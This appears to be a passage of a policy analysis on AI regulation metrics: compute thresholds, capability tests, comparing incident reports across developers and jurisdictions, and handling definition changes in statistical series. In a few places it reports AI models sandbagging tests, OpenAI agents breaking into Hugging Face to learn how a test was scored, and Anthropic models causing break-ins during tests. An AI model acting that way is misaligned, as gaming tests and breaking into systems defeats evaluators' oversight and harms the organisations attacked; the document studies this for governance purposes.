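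A cautious regulator would do better to keep a low compute threshold for light duties, such as notification, and use a more precise measure for demanding ones. Heim and Koessler support the general principle that cruder measures should go with lighter requirements.

### Measures that could supplement compute

Capability tests are the obvious supplement to a compute figure because they examine what the model can do. They pick up gains from better algorithms, distillation and inference compute if the testers get as much out of the model as a determined user would. But Heim and Koessler list serious weaknesses. It is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, small changes in wording can change the results, and a developer may choose the tests that suit it. A model may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Regulators have a recent reason to take such problems seriously, because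 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored.

Tests also have to wait until training has produced a model, whereas a compute forecast can trigger duties earlier, such as protecting the weights during training. The two measures therefore work best in sequence, and existing laws partly combine them. The European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they set and assess their own capability thresholds, but this applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so it does not cover an efficient model below 10^26 FLOP.

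"Effective compute" is a training-compute figure adjusted for gains in efficiency. If efficiency has risen ninefold since a reference year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 9×10^25. Heim and Koessler think this is useful inside companies but advise regulators against it for now. The adjustment depends on the test used to measure efficiency, so two honest analysts could get very different figures. An official who saw only the adjusted figure could not recover the original count.

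Company-level measures avoid having to decide what belongs to each model. SB 53 already has one, annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Revenue shows whether a company can afford extra duties, but it is a poor measure of its research, since a well-funded start-up may have a very capable model and almost no revenue.

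Spending on research compute would be more informative than a figure for the final training run. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's research and development spending on compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025. A $200 million training run would be 4% of the 2024 figure. The size of the final run has therefore become a weak measure of the resources behind a model, even though that is what it seems best suited to measure.

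A spending measure would also include teacher models and discarded runs without anyone having to assign them to a product, but it needs its own accounting rules. Epoch's $5 billion figure combines $3 billion for "compute to train models" with $2 billion for chips. Epoch got the $2 billion by doubling a $1 billion amortisation charge, on the assumption that OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over two years. Assuming four years instead would raise the total to $7 billion. A large research budget also doesn't show which of a company's models, if any, deserve attention.

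The simplest addition would be two company-wide totals in an annual report, one for research compute and one for inference compute. Verifying them would be harder. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but that none would be adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. For now, the accuracy of these totals would depend mostly on companies reporting honestly.

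### How the laws can be updated

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that amends details of a law without reopening the whole text. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to do this when necessary to reflect the state of the art, with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as possible reasons. It also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators.

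The Act doesn't make clear which way the threshold should move. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it. But a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a moving frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. They also think the mention of hardware efficiency may be a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips change who can afford a training run but not what the resulting model can do.

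An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to a report relayed by LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This order is unfortunate, because those criteria could catch the efficient models that no compute threshold will. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one.

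The July Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission appears not to have adopted a new threshold by early December 2026, and this delay matters more now that it can fine model providers.

California's process is slower because only the legislature can change the numbers. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and sends the legislature recommendations, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the legislature needs a year to act on each report, the largest training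 runs could grow fourfold in that time.

### Whether to keep recording compute

If a government decided that training compute no longer identified the models that matter and used capability tests instead, it would still have good reasons to require developers to report compute. The strongest is that nobody can measure efficiency without it. To track how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling, an analyst needs both the compute and the test scores for each model, over several years of models. Experiments to measure this at the frontier are too expensive, but developers already produce the data when they train and test their products.

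Officials can also use the figure to decide which models to investigate. Erben and colleagues suggest looking into those that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The explanation might be a false report, a powerful teacher model or a real advance in method, and a regulator would want to know about any of these.

Companies might report training compute more honestly, because a company with a model near 10^25 FLOP would have much less reason to choose the counting method that gives the lowest total.

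One objection to reporting training compute is that producing the figure is costly, although a developer that plans a training run has to estimate its compute anyway. A more serious objection is that people may keep treating the figure as a measure of danger because it is precise and easy to rank. A company with an efficient and dangerous model would then look safer than a rival with a large, mediocre one. The figure may also become meaningless as developers update models continuously and blur the line between training and use. These objections support publishing compute alongside test results and the inference budget used to produce them, and dropping it if developers can no longer say where a training run begins and ends.

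A government that stopped using compute as a trigger would still need another way to decide who has to report their compute. The EU has one, because Article 53 requires most providers of general-purpose models to document their compute whether or not they pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could raise that threshold and still request the figures. California has no such requirement, so its Department of Technology must advise on whether 10^26 is still the right threshold without any official record of how much compute developers use.

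## Comparing reports from different developers and countries

Incident reports or totals from two companies are comparable when differences between them reflect what happened, not how the companies defined, found or counted incidents. A company may file few reports because its model is safe, but also because it has few users, defines incidents narrowly or monitors poorly, and the total doesn't show which.

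Incident reports from different companies are comparable only if the companies use identical forms, share a definition of an incident, and put similar effort into detecting incidents. Without identical forms, one company might count injured people while another counts affected accounts. The analyst also needs to divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as users, sessions or agent-hours (the total time that agents spend working).

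Training-compute figures are easier to compare than incident reports, because a developer always knows when it has trained a model, and the figure doesn't need a denominator. The main obstacle is that counting rules differ.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers use the same form and the same definition, and an outside auditor somehow knows what share of its incidents each developer detects.

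| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 20 | 5 |
| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 25% |
| Incidents that occurred | 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 | 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 |
| Sessions | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Reports per billion sessions | 2 | 5 |
| **Incidents per billion sessions** | **2.5** | **20** |

B's true incident rate is eight times A's, even though A filed four times as many reports. Dividing reports by sessions without correcting for detection would put B's rate at only 2.5 times A's. If B improved its monitoring until it also caught 80% of incidents, it would file 16 reports instead of five, and a reader who saw only the totals would think its model had become about three times as dangerous.

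Small incident counts add uncertainty. If incidents occur independently, a count of five is consistent with a long-run average of about 1.6 to 11.7 at the 95% confidence level, and a count of 20 with an average of about 12 to 31. Expressed as reports per billion sessions, those ranges overlap, so an analyst without the detection figures couldn't be confident that B was worse. After correcting for detection, the ranges are 1.5 to 3.9 incidents per billion sessions for A and 6.5 to 47 for B, and they no longer overlap.

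The choice of denominator can even reverse the order. Suppose A runs a chatbot with three-minute sessions, while B runs an agent that works for an hour at a time. A's 10 billion sessions total 500 million hours, and B's 1 billion sessions total 1 billion hours. A then has 50 incidents per billion hours and B has 20. A report should give both rates, because incidents per session show how risky it is to start a task, while incidents per hour show how risky it is to leave an agent running.

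Some incidents don't involve users, so their rate can't be calculated per user. Anthropic's three break-ins happened during tests, so the natural denominator is the number of test runs. Six of 141,006 runs caused the break-ins, or about four in 100,000. The developer of a model with public weights may have no denominator at all, because other people run the model on their own computers. It will also hear of fewer incidents, so comparing it with a company that runs its own service would be unfair to both.

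### Unequal detection

In practice nobody knows the detection shares in the table. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how AI companies find incidents, using Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from tools for other kinds of service.

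These are shares of recorded incidents, which exclude any that nobody noticed. The monitors therefore reported at most about 62% of all incidents, and possibly far fewer.

Most of the incidents were also service failures rather than harms. Among the serious cases that Chen and colleagues studied closely, about half involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including faulty content filters. Users often had to report those, which makes sense because software can detect an unresponsive server more easily than wrong medical advice. People probably find more than 38.3% of the incidents that matter to safety regulators, although monitors may have improved since early 2024.

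Monitors also raise false alarms. The rate was 11.0% for generative AI services and 3.8% for the others. A company that reported every alert without checking it would therefore look worse than one that investigated first.

Effort also seems to vary between companies. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety documents of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described monitoring their models' outputs, and five were vague about it. Six described a channel for reporting problems, and five didn't mention one. A company may do more than it publishes, so the review is better evidence of uneven disclosure than of uneven monitoring.

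One way to estimate a detection share is to compare two independent lists of incidents. If a company's monitors find 60 incidents, outsiders report 40, and 24 are on both lists, then the monitors caught 60% of what the outsiders found. If they caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. Obvious incidents tend to be on both lists and subtle ones on neither, which makes the estimated total too low. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 duplicates among 602 candidate cases but does not estimate the number of missing incidents, because its sources overlapped and were not a random sample.

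A better method would be for an auditor to plant the same set of simulated failures in each company's logs and count how many led to a report. The test would have to cover employees as well as software, because people can misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the public collections count

Four public collections are the main sources for comparing AI incidents today. The table is based on descriptions by Kumar and colleagues and by Sidhu and colleagues.

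| Collection | Where cases come from | What it includes | How it classifies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, which editors group by event; anyone can submit | Alleged harms and near harms | Several optional taxonomies, none of which covers every case |
| OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) | News articles, clustered by event | Incidents and hazards | Harm, severity, people affected, place |
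| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources, which editors select by hand; anyone can submit | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Records from the AI Incident Database | The same cases | Cause, severity, and seven domains of risk with 24 subdomains |

The MIT tracker reuses cases from the AI Incident Database, so a rise in some type of harm that appears in both is only one piece of evidence. The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so an event reported confidentially to an authority would not count until somebody revealed it.

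All four depend on what journalists, researchers and companies choose to publish. AIM takes its cases from media outlets with high web traffic, according to Perset and colleagues, so it probably misses harms that only local or small-language newspapers cover. The OECD plans to accept submissions from the public, partly to make the data "more reflective of real-world patterns".

Kumar and colleagues show how large such distortions can be. Their registry contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, from 17 kinds of source. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of actual attacks or spontaneous failures, but in only five of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures, in which someone reports a weakness to the company concerned. The overall share of records involving real harm, 38%, mostly reflects the mix of sources. A country with many security researchers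 would contribute many harmless records, which would raise its total and lower its share of harmful cases.

A single publisher can also affect the results. In the registry's main group of 336 records, 24% involved real harm. Removing one security website raised the figure to 31%, because none of its 75 records involved harm. Removing the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, as they work for a company that sells agent-security products, but these calculations are a reason not to read too much into their own registry.

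The maintainers of one database of security breaches warn that disclosure laws skew its contents. These laws will skew AI incident data in the same way as more reports become public. A place that requires disclosure will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't.

### Whether two people classify a case alike

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

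Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

At Microsoft, two coders reached agreement scores between 0.89 and 0.93 when classifying the symptoms, causes and fixes of serious incidents. These scores are very high, but they come from the best of several rounds, and the two coders had worked out the categories together. Staff at rival companies who had only a form and its instructions would probably agree less often.

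The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. They did this instead of reporting a kappa, because their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels. Of the records in which the agent had acted, 33% involved real harm, but the figure could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the doubtful cases are resolved. Authorities that publish incident statistics could also give a range based on the disputed cases, which is more informative than a single percentage.

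### One event in three formats

A crosswalk is a table that maps the fields of one format onto those of another. The EU, California and OECD definitions all cover the following invented case. In April a developer blocks two attempts to copy a frontier model's weights. In May a thief copies them. In June the thief uses the model to disable the computers of a hospital in Spain, and two patients suffer permanent injuries because their treatment is delayed.

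The EU column below follows the Code of Practice, on which the Commission based its template. The OECD column uses the field names from a specification by the European standards body ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), which turns the OECD's criteria into a machine-readable record.

| Fact | EU template | SB 53 | OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in May, attack in June | Start and end dates | One date | Date of first occurrence (optional) |
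| Which model | Model involved | No field | Product and developer (optional) |
| Two patients injured | Harm and victims | Reason the event qualifies | Type and severity of harm; affected groups (optional) |
| A hospital in Spain | No field | No field | Country, industry, critical infrastructure (optional) |
| How the thief got in | Chain of events; root cause | Short description | Description |
| What the developer did next | Response; advice to authorities | No field | Action taken (optional) |
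| Blocked attempts in April | Connected near misses | No field | Additional information (optional) |
| Whether internal use was involved | No field | Yes or no | No field |

An official who converts the European report into the Californian form has to choose between the date of the theft and the date of the injuries, and must get the information about internal use from another source. Details of the model, the response and the blocked attempts are kept only if the official fits them into the short description. Converting the Californian report into the European form would leave most of the fields empty, so a European report converted to California's form and back would lose most of its content.

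The OECD format keeps more of the European report, but it has no separate fields for the root cause or the advice to authorities. The official also has to decide whether the event was a "serious incident" or a "disaster" on the OECD's scale, a distinction that isn't in the European report. Converting an OECD report to the European format loses the country and industry fields. The converted report would also lack an end date, and it might lack the model's name, which the OECD doesn't require.

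An OECD report is hard to convert into a California one because a severity of "serious" doesn't show whether the injuries followed from stolen weights, a loss of control or something else, and California's definition depends on the cause. A California report does give the reasons the event qualifies, and an official could use them to work out the OECD's type and severity of harm.

These losses are a good reason for authorities to exchange original reports along with any converted version. A crosswalk should also mark each pair of fields as equivalent, broader, narrower or missing, so that nobody mistakes a rough match for an exact one.

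If no patient had been hurt, only the EU would have required a report, on the AI Office's reading. The two totals would then differ even with perfect conversion, because a crosswalk cannot supply reports that nobody had to file. An analyst can compare the totals fairly by counting only events that must be reported in both places, such as thefts that led to injury, although this leaves few cases.

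### Work on a common standard

The OECD published its criteria in 2025 partly because it expected that aligning national schemes would be costly once countries had built them. It then asked the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, to turn the criteria into a standard. BSI, Britain's national standards body, posted the original proposal for comment on the page *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*. According to the proposal, separate national formats would hinder cooperation across borders and complicate compliance for international businesses.

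Work on the standard began in July 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Its name has since changed from a "framework" to "data elements" (ISO, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*). In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a working draft, an early stage, with three more versions to go before publication. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the project's editor, Garris, gives a target publication date of October 2027. The three American state laws and the European duties will all be in force by then, so the standard will come too late to prevent the differences it was meant to address.

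The working draft has 36 data elements, seven more than the OECD's list. It does not specify who must report, when or to whom. The new name is therefore accurate, because the standard would make the forms identical but not the triggers for reporting.

The ISO draft may also create a new difference, because it defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm" and includes near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards. Garris describes compatibility with the OECD's framework as a guiding principle, and the fields may well be compatible. But a country that used the ISO definition would report more incidents than one that used the OECD's, even if the same events happened in both. A required field that separated actual harm from near misses would solve this.

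ETSI has moved faster, publishing *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* in March 2026 along with the specification used in the crosswalk. The document sets up a directory in which any collection of incidents can be listed with its name, address and contact details. The directory makes collections easier to find but doesn't make their contents comparable.

The specification also needs better definitions. It takes "incident" and "serious hazard" from the OECD but "serious incident" from the EU AI Act. A plausible threat of serious harm to a community is therefore a serious hazard, but if the harm occurs, it isn't necessarily a serious incident, because the EU definition doesn't mention communities. The EU definition also covers breaches of fundamental-rights obligations only "under Union law", which is odd in a framework that ETSI calls global.

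*Artificial intelligence*, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers how AI systems log events and is planned for publication in June 2027. Common logging could help more with comparison than another reporting form would, because companies that record the same events have a similar chance of noticing when something goes wrong.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates standards, which set requirements, from assessment procedures, which test whether an organisation meets them. The ISO and ETSI projects are standards. Neither includes a test of how many incidents a company detects, so two companies could follow the same standard and still differ as much as A and B.

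### A shared core with local fields

Officials may object that a single format would suit no jurisdiction well. California needs to know why an event meets its definition of a critical safety incident, while the EU needs to know whether the event infringed rights that EU law protects. A form with every jurisdiction's fields would be long, and one with only the fields they all already use would collect almost as little information as California's four items.

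The proposal that BSI recorded has a reasonable answer, which is to share a common set of fields and let each country decide how to apply them and what to add. California could keep its questions about legal grounds and internal use, and the EU could keep its request for advice to authorities. The shared core would need only what comparison requires:

- the developer, the model and its exact version;
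- the dates when the incident began, when the developer detected it and when the last known harm occurred;
- the countries affected;
- whether harm occurred, and if so its type, severity and number of victims;
- how the developer found out, whether from a monitor, its own staff or an outsider;
- a plain account of what happened.

The most important addition to incident reports would be how the developer discovered the incident. This is missing from the nine items in the EU's Code, the four in SB 53 and ETSI's version of the OECD criteria. Usage figures are missing too, although the OECD has an optional field for how widely an organisation has deployed a system. These figures would fit better in a regular filing than in an incident report, since comparing incident rates also requires figures from companies that had no incidents. If the legislature allowed it, California could add sessions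 and agent-hours to the internal-use summaries that large developers already send. Rough ranges would be enough to reveal a difference as large as the one between A and B.

The core fields have to be compulsory, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. For 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues could not tell from public sources whether safeguards had worked. This suggests how often information is missing when nobody has to provide it, although those sources were not official forms. Most criteria in the OECD framework are optional, so two countries could both adopt it and still collect largely different information.

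Regulators should be wary of ranking companies by total incidents until they have tested how well each company detects them. Deaths and attacks on other organisations are safer to compare than minor harms, because they are more likely to become known even if the developer monitors poorly. But a developer can miss even break-ins if it doesn't look for them. Anthropic found its break-ins only when it searched its records.

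## Changing a reporting format without breaking the record

Changing a definition or method in the reporting form can make later figures impossible to compare with earlier ones. Statisticians call this a break in series.

A fixed reporting form goes out of date. A form from 2023 would probably have had no field for messages between agents, which turned out to be central to the attack on Hugging Face. Categories that predate the transformer are another example, though Sidhu and colleagues warn that continually revising them would destroy comparability over time. Rewriting the form after every unexpected incident would cause the same problem.

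### Techniques for keeping a series usable

An authority can split the form into a small core that almost never changes and modules that it replaces as the technology changes. The core should hold facts that will stay relevant for a long time, such as dates, the developer's name and the number of people hurt. Questions about an agent's tools or permissions belong in a module. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey works roughly this way, with core questions about whether firms use AI and a longer AI supplement that is added from time to time. The second supplement began on 17 November 2025 and covers 15 business functions, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026).

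It also helps to record what happened separately from how somebody classified it. Death certificates are a good model. The doctor writes the chain of conditions that led to the death, and coders then apply standard rules to choose the underlying cause (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001, *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*). If the rules change, coders can go back to the doctor's words and choose again. The free-text account in an AI incident report can serve the same purpose.

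Every report should carry the version number of the form, and the authority should keep each version's definitions online with the dates when they applied. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire is labelled "Content V4" and shows a revision date of 23 July 2025. A field whose meaning changes should also get a new name. If "end date" meant the day of the repair until 2027 and the day of the last harm afterwards, a spreadsheet would mix the two without warning.

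Revisions do less damage when they follow a published timetable, because companies can prepare and analysts know where to look for breaks. Casper and colleagues want officials to revisit compute thresholds and accounting standards regularly, such as every quarter or six months. That pace is reasonable for reviews but much too fast for changes to an incident definition. If the definition changed every quarter, an authority that receives 40 reports a year would have about ten under each version. It would be more sensible to change the modules once a year and the core every few years, with earlier changes allowed to close a dangerous gap.

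When a definition changes, officials can classify the same cases under both the old and new versions, a method called double coding, to measure how much of a rise or fall comes from the change. They can then restate the old figures, which means republishing them under the new definition. If the old records don't contain enough information for that, the only honest option is to mark the break by leaving a gap in the chart line, giving the date and reason for the change, and not calculating a trend across it.

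### Double coding with numbers

Suppose an authority receives 40 incident reports in one year and 70 in the next, after it has widened the definition of an incident. The apparent rise is 75%. Officials take a sample of cases and apply both definitions to each one. They find that 30 cases qualify under the old rule and 45 under the new one:

ratio = 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5

On the old basis, the second year's total is 70 ÷ 1.5, or about 47, which is about 17% more than the first year's 40. Converting the first year to the new basis instead gives 40 × 1.5 = 60, and the rise from 60 to 70 is also about 17%.

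This calculation assumes that the ratio in the sample holds for cases outside it, in any year the officials apply it. That assumption fails if the mix of incidents changes. For example, if the new rule adds mostly agent incidents and agents become much more common, the ratio will rise above 1.5, and dividing by 1.5 will make the old-basis figure too high.

The sample is also small. If all 30 old-rule cases are among the 45, the old rule covers two-thirds of the cases the new one does, but with 45 cases the 95% range for that share runs from about 52% to 79%. The second year's total on the old basis could therefore be anywhere from 36 to 55, and the true change anything from a 9% fall to a 38% rise. An authority with only 70 reports should apply both definitions to all of them instead of sampling, which would take an official a few days and remove this error.

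When a definition widens, the new reports still include everything the old rule covered, so officials can pick out those cases and continue the old series exactly. They can't extend the new series backwards with the same confidence, because nobody had to report the extra events in earlier years. When a definition narrows, officials can extend the new series backwards exactly, but they can't continue the old one with the same confidence because companies no longer have to report the excluded events. A definition that widens in one respect and narrows in another is the worst case because it causes both problems, and recoding the existing reports can't recover events that companies didn't report.

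### Death statistics and ICD-10

The best-documented example of double coding comes from American death statistics. The United States classifies causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths from 1999 onwards. The number of categories grew from about 5,000 to 8,000, and some rules for choosing the underlying cause changed.

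Anderson and colleagues coded 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths from 1996 under both revisions. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under the new revision by the number under the old one to get a comparability ratio. Septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood, went from 17,791 deaths to 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949.

| Cause of death | Ratio, ICD-10 to ICD-9 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
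| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders now treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more diseases |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | Coders now treat it as a consequence of HIV; a software error also played a part |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | Coders now ignore cardiac arrest if the certificate gives a more specific cause |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Deaths moved in from pneumonia and out to HIV and other categories |
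| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia, and it now includes septic shock |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Coders now accept any mention of Alzheimer's, not just a definite diagnosis |

Without these ratios, a reader would have seen a sudden fall of about 30% in pneumonia deaths and a sudden rise of more than half in Alzheimer's deaths. The cancer ratio is close to 1, but substantial numbers of deaths moved into and out of that category and nearly cancelled out. A researcher looking at individual records would find a much bigger change than the total suggests.

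The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* applies the septicaemia ratio to the state's own deaths. This restates the 1998 total as 379, close to the 376 deaths recorded in 1999. The original 1998 figure must have been about 318, so without the adjustment, deaths would have appeared to rise by 18%. The department gives a range of 375.3 to 382.7 for the restated figure, but this covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. A yearly count of this size can easily vary by almost 40 in either direction by chance alone.

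The constant-ratio assumption seems to have failed for Alzheimer's disease, because nearly all of the added deaths came from a neighbouring category, presenile dementia, whose terms doctors were using more every year. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio rose from 1.55 for 1996 deaths to at least 1.69 by 1998, and that it could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 22,725 Alzheimer's deaths of 1998 gives about 35,300, which is about 3,100 fewer than the total from adding the two old categories together, about 38,400.

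A national ratio may also not suit every group within the population. The US CDC warns against applying national ratios to particular ages, races or sexes, because these groups die of different causes. For the same reason, a ratio calculated from chatbot incidents would be a poor guide to incidents involving agents.

Coding at this scale was possible because software did most of it. The software rejected about a fifth of the records, and people had coded only 13,703 of those by the time the results came out. Errors in the software's decision tables also explain part of the drop in viral hepatitis and tuberculosis, so those two ratios partly reflected those errors. An authority that uses a language model to recode incident reports should have people check a sample from every category, including cases that are easy for the model.

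A smaller sample can be enough. For the previous change, from the eighth revision to the ninth, the National Center for Health Statistics drew 137,292 records from the deaths of 1976. It added 12,708 of that year's 48,265 infant deaths, about a quarter, so that this small group would have enough cases. The ninth revision took effect in 1979. Anderson and colleagues' ratios, by contrast, came out in May 2001, more than two years after the switch they covered, and were still preliminary. It would be better to do the double coding before a new form takes effect.

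Statisticians have also converted old records to match a new format. For one set of survey-linked death records, the National Center for Health Statistics recoded all deaths from before 1999 into groups comparable with ICD-10, so researchers can follow people's outcomes across the change. This is convenient, but the quality of the recoding depends on the source the coders use. A death certificate shows the other diseases the doctor listed, which are lost if the coders have only an old code of "pneumonia".

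### The crime figures for 2021

The FBI's change of crime-reporting system went worse, although the new format was better and its data could largely be converted to the old one. Under the old summary system, police forces sent in monthly totals and usually counted only the most serious offence in each incident. If a robber also stole a car, the car theft was left out. The new system, NIBRS, keeps a detailed record of each incident, with all its offences, victims and circumstances. An analyst can apply the old counting rule to those records and get roughly the old totals.

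The FBI gave police agencies about five years' notice and stopped accepting the old summary totals at the start of 2021. Many agencies weren't ready, and only about 60% of them, covering roughly two-thirds of the population, sent NIBRS data for that year. New York City and Los Angeles were among those missing. The FBI had to estimate the rest, with margins of error so wide that it couldn't say with confidence whether violent crime had gone up or down. For 2022 it accepted summary totals again.

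Most of the harm came from forces that stopped reporting rather than from the new definitions. Statisticians can't correct for this with a comparability ratio, because a ratio calculated from the forces that switched doesn't reliably apply to those that didn't, and the missing forces weren't a random sample.

AI authorities could repeat this mistake by replacing a four-item form with a long one on a single day. There are few frontier developers, so one late company could leave a large share of incidents out of the data. An authority should accept the old form for an overlap period, perhaps a year, and retire it only when every large developer has successfully filed on the new one. A change in who must report can also distort the totals. When New York's and Illinois's reporting duties begin in January 2027, a count of American reports will jump even if nothing about the models changes.

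### One question about AI use

The Census Bureau's survey used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. In Goldschlag's comparison for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, the old measure rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, and the new measure was 17.3% in November.

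The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes nearly all of this jump to the question's wording. The old measure had been growing by about 0.27 percentage points a month, so two more months at that pace would have brought it to about 10.5%. Even at three times the pace it would have reached only 11.6%, so the wording explains most of the difference.

But that estimate relies on a trend, which is a weaker method than double coding. The firms surveyed in September answered a different question from those surveyed in November, so nobody can see how the same firm would have answered both. The bureau could have measured the effect directly by giving half of the firms the old question for a few survey rounds. More easily, it could have tried the broader wording in the supplement and left the core question alone. Changing the core question in the same month that the new supplement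 started lost much of the benefit of keeping the two separate.

Multiplying every industry's old figure by a single correction factor of 1.73 would give wrong results for many industries, because the gap between the measures varies by industry, as Goldschlag finds. His figures for individual industries also have standard errors of 1 to 3 percentage points.

A third definition gives another figure. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the supplement, 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, while in 23% of firms, workers used it for their tasks. A newspaper that took 10% from one table and 23% from another could wrongly report that AI use had more than doubled in a few months.

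The Federal Reserve (2026) clearly documents a change in question wording in a chart of AI adoption. A note under the chart gives the month of the change and both wordings, and an appendix has the full questions. This takes very little work, so any authority can do it, even one that lacks the resources for double coding.

### METR's re-measured models

The research organisation METR measures how capable AI agents are. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR released a new version of these estimates, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). For this version, METR increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228, rewrote some of the old ones and moved the tests to different software.

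METR then tested older models again. This was possible for only 14 of the 33 models with earlier estimates, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Some of the results moved a long way:

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
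| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is 16 times that of the later GPT-4 under version 1.0 and 59 times under version 1.1. Remeasuring only GPT-5 and comparing it with the old figure for GPT-4 would have given 25 times, which matches neither version. No single conversion factor could have fixed this, because version 1.1 lowered the older models' horizons and raised those of the newer ones.

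The choice of version also affects the trend. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 with the new version. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but it means about 26% more doublings a year. The two sets of models overlap but aren't identical, so some of the difference may come from which models METR retested.

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the change, with METR's old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 joined to the new series. Joining series this way is acceptable as long as the chart marks the old points, as METR's does. But early progress now looks slower and recent progress faster, which the overall doubling time doesn't show.

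The best part of the design is that METR tested the new software separately, by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Some results changed by a third. GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while others rose. Three models run on the new tasks scored almost the same with either software. These results let METR conclude that the software caused a fairly small part of the change and that most of it came from the tasks and random variation. An authority that changes its incident definition and online form at the same time should test them separately too, or it won't know which one caused a rise in reports.

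METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated results page, keeps versions 1.0 and 1.1 under separate labels, along with the raw data and analysis code. But in March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. The fix doesn't appear to have its own version number, so two different figures for the same model may both be called 1.1. Corrections, like new methods, should therefore have their own version number and date.

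### Applying this to incident reports

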